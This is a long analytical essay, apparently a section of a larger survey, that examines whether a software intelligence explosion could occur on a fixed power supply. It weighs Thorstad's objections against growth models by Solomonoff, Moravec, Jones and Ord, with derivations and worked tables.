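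Defenders mostly accept that research gets harder as AI improves, but deny that this rules out accelerating progress. A commenter on *Summary*, a digest of the article on a discussion site for effective altruists, replied that progress can still accelerate if research output grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, but doubles the rate at which AI systems do research. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that less than 7. If each doubling instead requires 2.5 times as much research, the second takes 15 months and the third about 19. Tadepalli built rising difficulty into a growth model and found that a software intelligence explosion still occurs whenever returns to research exceed 1.

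Thorstad's own example supports the defenders. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over about 21 doublings of transistor counts, so each doubling required only about 14% more research than the last. Progress would have sped up if each doubling had let computers raise total research output by more than 14%. Computers did not add that much, because people did nearly all the research at the time. The evidence for software is less clear. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, judges that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth but that the evidence is not conclusive. In all these models, harder ideas slow progress, but they prevent acceleration only if the difficulty rises fast enough.

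### Bottlenecks and scarce resources

Thorstad argues that bottlenecks limit how much AI research can accelerate. If nine-tenths of the work in a process can speed up without limit but the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part might be software that is hard to improve, or physical work such as mining materials, building chip factories or generating electricity. He thought it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

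*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, answers a list of possible bottlenecks from Sandberg and concludes that they are unlikely to matter much. A better reply is that the share of work that stays slow can shrink. If it falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the limit on the overall speedup rises from ten-fold to a hundred-fold. In Tadepalli's model, research capacity eventually grows at the rate of effective compute growth or the rate at which the shrinking share of human-only tasks eases the limit on research, whichever is slower. A bottleneck therefore limits the rate of growth but doesn't necessarily stop it. Thorstad's point is stronger for physical steps than for mental ones, because a more intelligent system can take over a human task much sooner than it can finish building a power station.

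His argument from physical constraints also begins with Moore's law. Packing more transistors into the same area has increased the energy that chips must handle so much that overheating limits their design. Leading transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He expected any other route to better AI to meet similar obstacles eventually.

A reader of *Summary* asked whether this meant that energy costs had risen faster than computation, which the reader said would be a decisive point but false. The reply cited the difficulty of removing heat from chips and a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that reaching human-level AI would take an energy revolution. The reader was right that energy per operation has fallen in leading chips, but heat per unit of chip area can rise at the same time. Total power has also risen, and Thorstad's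 constraint applies to that total. The constraint is a serious obstacle for scenarios that need much more hardware, but a much smaller one for a software intelligence explosion.

### Are computers 33 million times more intelligent?

Thorstad's most distinctive argument is that intelligence grows less than proportionally with hardware. Leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, he argued, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which many people would find absurd. He also cited a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In each field, exponential growth in computing had brought roughly linear gains.

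One reply is that "33 million times more intelligent" assumes a unit of intelligence, which nobody has. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked whether a computer that extracts twice as many square roots per second is twice as smart, or smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. Between 1972 and 2022, chips improved by a factor of 33 million on the first scale, or by 25 points on a scale that adds one point per doubling.

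Thorstad partly anticipated this. He asked anyone who accepts the larger number to define the intelligence in question and explain why it would bring a proportional ability to design better machines. That is reasonable, but his own claim of "less than proportional" gains also has a definite meaning only on a chosen scale, and the linear gains he cites partly reflect the scoring systems, as with Elo points in chess. The objection refutes the literal claim that intelligence has multiplied with transistor counts, but it doesn't show that returns are too low for an explosion.

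The stronger reply is to count research output instead of measuring intelligence, as the commenter who had argued that progress could outpace difficulty also suggested. If AI systems make a year of a researcher's work cheap enough quickly enough, the amount of research could grow hyperbolically, whatever intelligence turns out to be. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper that Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought co-wrote in reply to Thorstad and other sceptics, takes this approach. Its default assumption is that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute.

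A critic responded on the discussion page that doubling a chatbot's thinking time doesn't double the quality of its answers, and that identical copies would share blind spots. Davidson's co-author replied that copies would work on different problems in parallel, and compared them to duplicates of a talented engineer, Ava. Every copy of Ava would be as good as the first, whereas a company that hires more people must eventually accept weaker candidates. The critic granted that a few copies might bring proportional gains but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to suffer from groupthink.

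Both points are plausible, but at different scales. A few copies can divide up a list of unrelated experiments, but a million copies would each need something useful to do. With hardware and software efficiency fixed, twice as many copies need twice the power, so assuming that research output grows in proportion to the number of copies amounts to reading (a), with research output as the measure of capability.

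### How long would growth have to continue?

Thorstad also argued that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He understood the hypothesis to require accelerating growth through several factors of ten, and noted that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to increase a thousand-fold. Many growth trends slow before then. In 1960 a well-known model extrapolated world population growth and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

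Some defenders deny that the claim is extraordinary. The commenter who proposed counting research output pointed to a 2020 study by David Roodman, which suggests that long-run economic growth has been roughly hyperbolic, so further acceleration would be unsurprising. But the population forecast relied on a similar pattern, which didn't last. Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines reaching a high level of general capability.

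Another reader of *Summary* questioned whether growth must be sustained, arguing that if AI systems overtook people within a few days, people would lose control of their future even if progress then slowed. The answer was that a short burst would resemble the growth of the world's population since 1800, which was impressive but not a break in history. The reader's argument is stronger, because the effect depends on how far capability has risen by the time growth slows, not on how long the growth lasted.

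*Rebooting the Singularity* defends the singularity hypothesis by drawing a similar distinction, between a weak version and a strong one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to support but nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on the same criticisms, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

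The weaker claim could also be true with far less energy. If three doublings of effective compute came from extra power alone, a 100-megawatt system would need 800 megawatts, less than 3% of the capacity of all AI data centers at the end of 2025.

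## Can the standard growth equations explode on a fixed power supply?

Better software could instead produce the same three doublings without extra power. Growth equations describe whether such doublings would come faster and faster. Researchers have written these equations for AI since at least 1985.

### Solomonoff's accelerating computers

In the best-known version, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and then equally capable AI systems take over. After two years their speed doubles, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months. This growth is hyperbolic, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls this Solomonoff's law, after the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, and gives it in Yudkowsky's 1996 wording.

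Solomonoff's own model was a little different, because it tracked the cost of computing. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, relative to its size at the start. R is the yearly spending on AI researchers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending enlarges the community, and a larger community makes computing cheaper. Solomonoff chose A so that the original community would halve the cost of computing every four years, so a community twice as large would halve it every two. His model starts when 10,000 human-level machines, enough to match all the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 million. At a constant $10 million a year, c reaches infinity after about 11 years. With ten times the spending it takes less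 than five years, and with a tenth of the spending it takes more than 21.

Neither version includes the power that the machines use. In Solomonoff's model, the effect of including it depends on how power relates to price. A human-level machine initially costs $10,000, and suppose it draws one kilowatt. If a dollar's worth of hardware always draws the same power, each year's purchases add one megawatt, and the whole stock draws only about 11 megawatts when the equations reach infinity, so operations per joule must also become infinite. If each human-level machine still needs a kilowatt as prices fall, making the community 100 times larger takes about a gigawatt, and an infinite community takes infinite power.

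Solomonoff expected his equations to break down before anything became infinite, though he thought 100-fold growth very likely within the 11 years. He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling. They had fallen because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" in technologies not yet discovered. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that Moore's law has also needed more and more capital, and that factories take time to produce each new generation of chips.

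### How much feedback does a singularity need?

The roboticist Hans Moravec tried weaker assumptions. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) relates computing power, V, to the world's knowledge, W. He first supposed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computing power grows exponentially. If computers add it at a rate proportional to V, the result is a singularity. Moravec then called the starting assumption "surely too optimistic", since much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. But the result was still a singularity when he reduced V to W², and growth became exponential only when he reduced it to W.

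Moravec arrived at V = W² by assuming that the computing power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. If the number of computers stays fixed, V = W and there is no singularity. So if each computer draws the same amount of electricity as before, the V = W² singularity needs a power supply that grows without limit. The V = e^W version doesn't need one, because it relies on miniaturization, which improves each computer.

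In a later note, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced these equations with a single one:

dx/dt = x^q

If x starts at 1 and the growth exponent q is above 1, the equation has a singularity at time 1/(q − 1). If x initially grows at a rate of 100% a year, the singularity comes after one year when q is 2, after ten years when q is 1.1 and after a hundred years when q is 1.01. When q is exactly 1, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. Other forms of the equation can behave differently, but most recent models of AI research use this one.

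### Faster or better, inward or outward

Hutter objected that Solomonoff's law describes a "speed explosion", which need not be an intelligence explosion. In a world with only tic-tac-toe, a player could easily learn a perfect strategy, and running a million times faster would not improve its play. Likewise, humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster. Hutter admitted that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, since many algorithms give better answers with more computing.

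He also distinguished two directions of growth. In an "inward" explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes increasingly efficient computers. In an "outward" explosion, a growing amount of matter becomes computers whose efficiency, including computing per unit of energy, stays fixed. An inward explosion can run on a fixed power supply, while an outward one needs power in proportion to its size. A software intelligence explosion is a narrow form of inward explosion in which even the chips stay the same.

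Hutter thought this narrow form "seems implausible", even with better algorithms. His main reason was that a fixed amount of computing limits the intelligence of any individual that runs on it. That limit may well exist, but the objection is convincing only if present systems are already fairly close to it, which Hutter did not show.

### Adding energy to the equation for ideas

Recent models start from the economics of research. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to explain why industrial economies had not behaved as earlier theories implied, with more research bringing ever faster growth. His equation for the production of ideas, applied here to software efficiency, S, is:

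dS/dt = δ × L^λ × S^(1−β)

- L is research labor, and δ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- λ is the penalty for crowding. Researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts, so λ is normally no more than 1. If it is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.52 times as fast.
- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.4, each doubling of S reduces the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by about a quarter.

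If the number of human researchers is constant and β is positive, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Jones therefore concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth, which supplies more researchers.

AI can supply them in another way. When better software halves the computing that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. If AI systems do all the research, and all the power goes to running them, research labor is proportional to effective compute:

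L = S × η × P

(The number of researchers per unit of effective compute can go into δ.) Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dS/dt = δ × (S × η × P)^λ × S^(1−β)

dS/dt = δ × (η × P)^λ × S^(1+λ−β)

Now hold hardware efficiency, η, and power, P, fixed. Everything in front of the last term is a constant, k, and the equation becomes:

dS/dt = k × S^q, where q = 1 + λ − β

This is Moravec's equation again, and it leads to a singularity whenever q is above 1. Doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers, which speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ, but it also makes the problems harder, which slows progress by a factor of 2^β. The loop therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β.

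That condition is equivalent to r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. Papers use these symbols inconsistently. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses r for a ratio of this kind, while *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the exponent called q here. The threshold is 1 for both, but their values differ: if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and q is 1.2.

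In Jones's equation, if human research labor grows at a steady percentage rate, software efficiency eventually grows at r times that rate. Researchers can therefore estimate the ratio r from the past by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort.

Solomonoff's law is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0, in which extra researchers never get in one another's way and ideas never become harder to find. Hal Finney objected to Moravec's equations on both points in a mailing-list message quoted in Hanson (1999), *Re: Hans Moravec*. He argued that diminishing returns would set in and that coordinating more computers and people would cause "friction". The modern equation includes both effects, which lower q from 2, but not necessarily to below 1.

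### Two cases on the same power supply

In this model, each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and λ is 0.6.

If β is 0.4, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. The doubling times are 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 months and so on. They add up to 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, at which point S is infinite.

If β is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so there is no singularity. The second doubling takes almost seven months and the tenth takes about 21.

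The table adds the borderline case, in which λ and β are equal.

| β | r | q | 2nd doubling | 10th doubling | Time for S to reach 1,024 times the start | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months | after 46 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | never |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 10 years | never |

When r is below 1, progress slows but continues. Even in the last row, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in about ten years.

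The power supply is constant in each case. Its size affects k, which sets the pace of progress, but not q. With λ at 0.6, doubling the power makes progress 1.52 times as fast, so in the first row the singularity comes after 31 months instead of 46. With a tenth of the power, it comes after about 15 years. In the last row, no fixed supply, however large, would make progress accelerate. In this model, a cap on power can therefore delay an explosion but cannot prevent one if r is above 1.

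Growing power or more efficient chips could make up for an r below 1. In the last row, q would rise above 1 if η × P grew by more than a third of a percent for every 1% increase in S. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, compared with 65% for improvements in chip technology alone and 80% for the production of more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) combines several such loops in a simulation. Full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. But the model also lets higher economic output pay for more research, so the result may not hold with a fixed supply of chips and power.

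### Unlimited work from each joule

The growth in the first row comes entirely from getting more work out of each joule. Suppose a 100-megawatt site starts with 100,000 AI researchers, each drawing one kilowatt. After ten doublings, in month 35, it runs about 100 million researchers on one watt each. After twenty, in month 43, it runs about 100 billion on one milliwatt each. After forty, less than three months later, each researcher draws about a billionth of a watt. The equation allows this because it puts no upper limit on S.

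So these models need the software half of reading (b), that capability per joule can keep rising, and a literal singularity needs it to keep rising forever. They don't need power to grow, or capability to be proportional to power as in reading (a). With λ at 0.6, research output rises proportionally less than the power supply does.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) explicitly includes a power supply in its model. Capability speeds up its own improvement both directly and by making algorithms more efficient. If the exponents for these two effects add up to more than 1, capability reaches infinity "even with frozen resources", the same conclusion as in the derivation from Jones.

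They then show how a power cap could rule this out. Because of the Landauer limit, a fixed power supply allows only a certain number of bit erasures per second. Jafari and colleagues also assume a maximum gain in capability per erased bit. Under that assumption, better algorithms cannot raise the rate of improvement without limit, and a singularity is impossible as long as the direct effect of capability is no more than proportional. The Landauer limit alone isn't enough for the proof, because without a maximum gain per bit, software could keep getting more out of the same number of erasures. The standard equation doesn't include a ceiling on what software can do with each physical operation.

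### What a ceiling changes

Software efficiency almost certainly has a ceiling, since any program needs some operations to do useful work. Progress could also stall well below that ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even an ideal neural network might fall far short of the best algorithm for the same amount of computing, and that missing training data could hold back an otherwise very intelligent system.

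Forethought adds a ceiling by letting r fall by the same amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero and progress stops. Its researchers guess that software could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient after AI has fully automated AI research. The range is wide because they based it partly on comparisons with how efficiently people learn and partly on guesses about how far software might surpass that efficiency.

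The next table applies this method to λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, using both ends of the range. As before, it leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

| Ceiling on S, relative to the start | Time to reach 1,000 times the start | Time to reach a million times the start | Fastest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 months | 43 months | none, as they keep getting shorter |
| 10^16 | 36 months | 52 months | about 6 weeks |
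| One million | 41 months | about 380 years | 3.3 months |

Both ceilings remove the singularity, but they delay the first thousand-fold gain by only one to six months. With either ceiling, progress speeds up until r falls below 1, then slows down. If r starts at 1.5, this happens a third of the way to the ceiling, counted in doublings. With the lower ceiling, doublings are already getting longer after the eighth, and the last few take decades or centuries.

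The exact figures depend on how r declines, and Forethought's researchers say their assumption about this could be too aggressive or too conservative. But the comparison shows that an explosion on a fixed power supply requires software to start far enough below its ceiling and r to stay above 1 for long enough.

### Can a billion researchers work at once?

The standard equation also keeps λ constant. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.52 times as fast, whether they increase from one to two or from 50 billion to 100 billion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Similarly, in AI research,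 more chips can run more experiments side by side, but an experiment that depends on an earlier result can't start until that result is available.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating research can raise that limit. If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may speed up exponential growth without making the growth rate rise indefinitely.

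Solomonoff suspected the opposite in an afterthought to his 1985 paper: a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas far more completely than people can. In Jones's equation, that would mean a λ above 1. Trammell agrees that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share all their code and results. He expects this to bring a large one-time gain rather than an unlimited one. That seems the safer assumption, since better communication can't remove the need to wait for results.

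Under a limit of this kind, once a site has more AI researchers than it can usefully employ, running more would bring little benefit, whether they come from better software or from a larger power supply.

### More researchers or smarter ones?

All these equations measure how much AI labor a joule can provide, not how intelligent each AI system is, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also calls the result a "labour explosion". The paper suggests treating such models as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also use their time to design more intelligent systems, and presumably would if that brought faster progress.

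Making AI systems smarter could still be much harder than making them cheaper. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy argued this in a 2018 blog post, citing the linear rise in chess programs' Elo ratings. If designing machines is like playing chess, the post argued, a much more intelligent machine would be only a slightly better designer. The rate of improvement would then grow with the logarithm of intelligence, so intelligence would rise only slightly faster than linearly.

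The choice of scale weakens this argument, as it does Thorstad's use of chess. The argument also doesn't address the feedback in the Jones-type models, which comes from the number of researchers, but it does apply to the next step, from abundant labor to more intelligent systems. If each doubling of S adds only a fixed amount to intelligence, a million-fold rise in S adds about 20 times that amount.

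Those steps could still be large. Forethought estimates that the effective compute used to develop AI has recently grown about ten-fold a year, so a million-fold increase would match about six years of recent progress. OpenAI took about that long to get from GPT-2, an early language model that could barely stay on topic, to o3, which could work through difficult math and programming problems.

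## Does the result depend on the equation chosen?

The growth models based on Jones's work all lead to the equation dS/dt = k × S^q. This form is convenient because one number, q, covers three kinds of growth: slower than exponential if q is below 1, exponential if it equals 1, and faster than exponential if it is above 1. But nobody has derived the equation from facts about AI research, and other forms give explosive growth without a singularity. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, worked out how much the result depends on the choice of equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026.

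### A general test for a singularity

Ord replaced the power of S with an unspecified function, f:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here A is whatever the feedback loop improves, such as software efficiency, and it grows only while f(A) stays above zero. Growth is super-exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually exceeds every fixed rate.

To find out when A reaches infinity, we can add up the time it spends at each level. If a system is improving by 50 units a year, it gains one unit in a fiftieth of a year. In general, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from the starting level, A₀, takes:

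t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, there is a singularity at time t*. Otherwise, A may grow extremely fast but never reaches infinity. Three examples, using natural logarithms, show how the test works.

- **f(A) = A².** The integral is 1/A₀, which is finite, so there is a singularity. For A^q in general, the integral is finite whenever q is above 1 and infinite otherwise. Growth is also super-exponential exactly when q is above 1, so under a power law all super-exponential growth must end in a singularity.
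- **f(A) = A log A.** The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But if u = log A, the equation becomes du/dt = u. The logarithm of A therefore grows exponentially, and A itself grows as a double exponential, A₀ raised to the power e^t. It never reaches infinity.
- **f(A) = A (log A)².** Now du/dt = u², which is the first example again with u in place of A. The logarithm reaches infinity at a finite date, and so does A.

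The table compares these equations with ordinary exponential growth and with the power law for q = 1.2. Each starts at A = e (about 2.72), where log A is 1, with a constant chosen so that growth begins at 100% a year.

| f(A) is proportional to | Time to 1,000 times the start | Time to a million times | Time to a trillion times | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.9 years | 13.8 years | 27.6 years | never |
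| A log A | 2.1 years | 2.7 years | 3.4 years | never |
| A^1.2 | 3.7 years | 4.7 years | just under 5 years | after 5 years |
| A (log A)² | 10.5 months | 11.2 months | 11.6 months | after 1 year |
| A² | 9 hours short of 1 year | 32 seconds short of 1 year | a fraction of a second short of 1 year | after 1 year |

The second and third rows show that an equation with a singularity does not always grow faster than one without. The A log A equation has no singularity, but it stays ahead of the A^1.2 equation until both have grown about 10^64-fold, far more than any real system could grow.

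Ord found a family of such equations between exponential growth and the power laws. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, still without a singularity, and more factors of this kind can be added. He suggested that research might follow A log A because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work, so each of A researchers might contribute in proportion to log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same form in 2003, since he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord conceded that the family covers a narrow range, and that crowding or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it. He would have put the family in a footnote if he had not also considered how long each round of improvement takes.

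### Growth in steps

A differential equation assumes that improvement is continuous and that every tiny gain feeds back immediately, but real feedback takes time. In Ord's example, a microphone is 30 meters from its loudspeaker, and the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. In AI research, the steps can last months or years. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time, a term also used for epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

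In the stepwise version of the equation, each generation adds f(A) to the level reached by the last:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

If every generation takes the same time, no choice of f can produce a singularity, because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if generations get shorter but never shorter than some minimum.

A fixed generation time prevents A from becoming infinite but still allows an intelligence explosion. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after exactly one year in the continuous equation. With one generation a year, A instead goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then reaches 3.3 million in the fifth year and about 11 trillion in the sixth. With monthly generations that each add a twelfth as much, A is only about 7 after a year but passes 5 million after 18 months.

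Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, but doubling times can shrink towards zero while generation times stay fixed. In the yearly example, A doubles almost 22 times in the sixth generation, an average of once every 17 days, though the generation still takes a year.

### Ord's theorem

Ord then let the generation time vary. His theorem states that A has a singularity if and only if two conditions both hold:

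1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, the loop completes only finitely many generations before any date, so A is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total. A singularity therefore requires both a finite total time and an infinite total gain. When both conditions hold, for any given level, some generation passes it, because the gains add up to infinity. That generation finishes before the finite total time runs out, so A passes every level before a fixed date.

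Two patterns of shrinking generation times show how strict the first condition is. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the first takes a year, the second six months and the third four months. Ten generations take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. The total rises slowly but has no limit, because the third and fourth generations together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. If the nth generation instead takes 1/2^n years, ten generations take about nine hours less than a year, and infinitely many take one year in total. Solomonoff's law meets the condition in the same way.

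The second condition is much easier to meet. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation number, a pattern discussed earlier in connection with Chalmers, a system needs about 620 generations to double. Yet even this process would reach infinity in a finite time if each generation took half as long as the last. Ord concluded that singular growth depends almost entirely on shortening the loop, not on getting more from each round.

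That is correct as mathematics but can mislead as a guide to what would happen. Ord illustrated the theorem with a pair of extreme cases:

- In one, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, but starting from 1, A reaches about 10^620 in just over two years.
- In the other, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. There is a singularity, but it arrives after about 101 years, and A has risen by only about 100 after 64 years.

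The first process is far more worrying for anyone concerned about sudden changes in AI. Ord acknowledged that his categories describe what happens as A or time approaches infinity, while any real process departs from the equations at some finite point. He hoped the categories would still be useful for real processes, but did not claim that they must be.

### What can measured returns show?

Researchers estimate r or q from a limited range of past progress. Ord argued that such measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless one also assumes the form of f. The test adds up time over every level from the present to infinity, so the result always depends on levels nobody has observed.

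For example, suppose the rate of improvement is proportional to A log A, and economists measure it when A is about 148, where log A is 5. Near that level, a 1% rise in A makes improvement 1.2% faster. If they assume a power law, they will estimate q at 1.2 and predict a singularity. The table compares this prediction with the true path if growth is 100% a year when they measure it.

| Years after the measurement | Predicted growth in A (power law) | True growth in A (A log A) |
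|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.05-fold | 3.03-fold |
| 2 | 12.9-fold | 11.7-fold |
| 3 | 98-fold | 61-fold |
| 4 | 3,125-fold | about 460-fold |
| 5 | infinite | about 5,400-fold |

The paths differ by 1% after one year and about 9% after two. Current estimates of software progress, which range from two-fold to six-fold a year, are far too rough to distinguish them. Even rising growth rates don't necessarily lead to a singularity. In Ord's example, a system improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential, but there would be no singularity.

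The opposite error is also possible. Returns that look too weak at present levels could strengthen later, for instance when AI systems take over a kind of work that had been holding research back. They could also weaken. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, explains that the simulation combines human and AI work in a form that excludes bottlenecks. With bottlenecks, growth would trail off unless automation spread to new tasks fast enough. The column adds that near the threshold, even explosive growth may take many decades to become visible in economic output.

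Ord still counts measured returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion and returns below it as some evidence against. He would also look at how the returns are changing, and at how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long first stage of training) and the reinforcement learning that follows it. His objection arguably applies less to short-range forecasts than to forecasts of a singularity. In the table, the wrong equation does well for the first ten-fold improvement, and an improvement of that size could be enough to matter.

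The public debate in autumn 2026 was mostly about measured returns. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, the futurist Ramez Naam calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November post on the economics blog Noahpinion, discusses such arguments alongside a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If Ord is right, we can't conclude from Naam's figure that the loop will stay too weak, or from METR's that progress is heading for a singularity.

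### A faster exponential, then a plateau

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. By his rough estimates, designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest features on today's chips, takes decades. Designing better pretraining takes months. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, can take seconds. But he expects loops this short to run out of improvements quickly if the model doesn't change. AI could shorten the longer loops a great deal, but each probably has some minimum.

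He therefore sketched a likely course for an explosion in four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. If each generation still brings the same percentage gain, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
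4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum length, infinitely many generations would fit into ten years. If no generation can take less than a month, the loop reaches that limit after about nine years and completes only 33 generations in ten. Those 33 generations would improve software efficiency more than eight billion-fold if each doubled it, but only 23-fold if each added 10%. In the theorem, the size of each gain hardly affects whether there is a singularity, but once generations have a minimum length, it largely determines how far the explosion goes.

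Phase 2 might not happen at all. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Ord called an intelligence explosion unlikely but credible. He doubted that AI systems could yet supply the conceptual breakthroughs that research may need. Even if they could completely replace human researchers, he thought it unclear whether progress would speed up before levelling off or just level off. He added that the theory gives little indication of whether an exponential's doubling time would be a week or a decade, and that the curve's shape may hardly matter if the ceiling is close. He said Tom Davidson's best guess was about five years of progress in one year, followed by a plateau.

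### How much energy does each generation get?

Ord's paper has no term for power. It comes closest to discussing energy in a list of possible ceilings, which includes a limit on intelligence per unit of resource. Ord noted there that our solar system has only one star and that expanding beyond it would be slow. But his results are directly relevant to what the models assume about energy.

At a fixed power, P, a generation that lasts T seconds can use at most P × T joules. If generation times shrink towards zero, so does the energy available to each generation. Take a 100-megawatt site where the nth generation takes 1/2^n years. The first generation gets six months and about 440 gigawatt-hours. The fortieth gets 29 millionths of a second and 0.8 watt-hours, slightly more than Ostrovsky's estimate for one chatbot reply. The site would have to design, test and deploy a better AI system with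 that much time and energy. A singularity on a fixed power supply therefore requires both that work per joule grow without limit and that the energy needed to create a successor fall towards zero.

A minimum generation time removes this requirement, and the power supply may help set that minimum. A recent frontier training run would use about 10^14 joules on the idealized chips described at the start. Suppose each generation uses ten times that much energy in total, including its experiments. It would then take about four months at 100 megawatts, or about 12 days at a gigawatt. Better software could shorten both times, but not if developers use the savings for larger models or more experiments. Extra power also would not shorten any step that has to wait for an earlier result.

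Generation times are longest where the loop involves building things. According to *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2025), the software loop has the shortest delays, mainly from training new models, while the loop for producing more chips has the longest, because it requires new factories. So even if AI did all of the design work, gains in hardware efficiency that depend on new factories, and increases in power that depend on new power plants, would arrive in slow steps. The steps could still be large, but only finitely many could arrive before a fixed date.

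The choice of equation also determines how far a model extrapolates work per joule. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the power law gives a million-fold improvement on a fixed power supply after 43 months and an infinite one after 46. If doublings instead stopped getting shorter after the tenth, the million-fold improvement would take 52 months, and there would be no singularity.

Both versions require each joule to do a million times as much useful work by that point. They differ only later, when the power law requires work per joule to rise without limit. Dropping the singularity therefore removes the least plausible part of the energy assumption, but an intelligence explosion still needs the millionfold increase.

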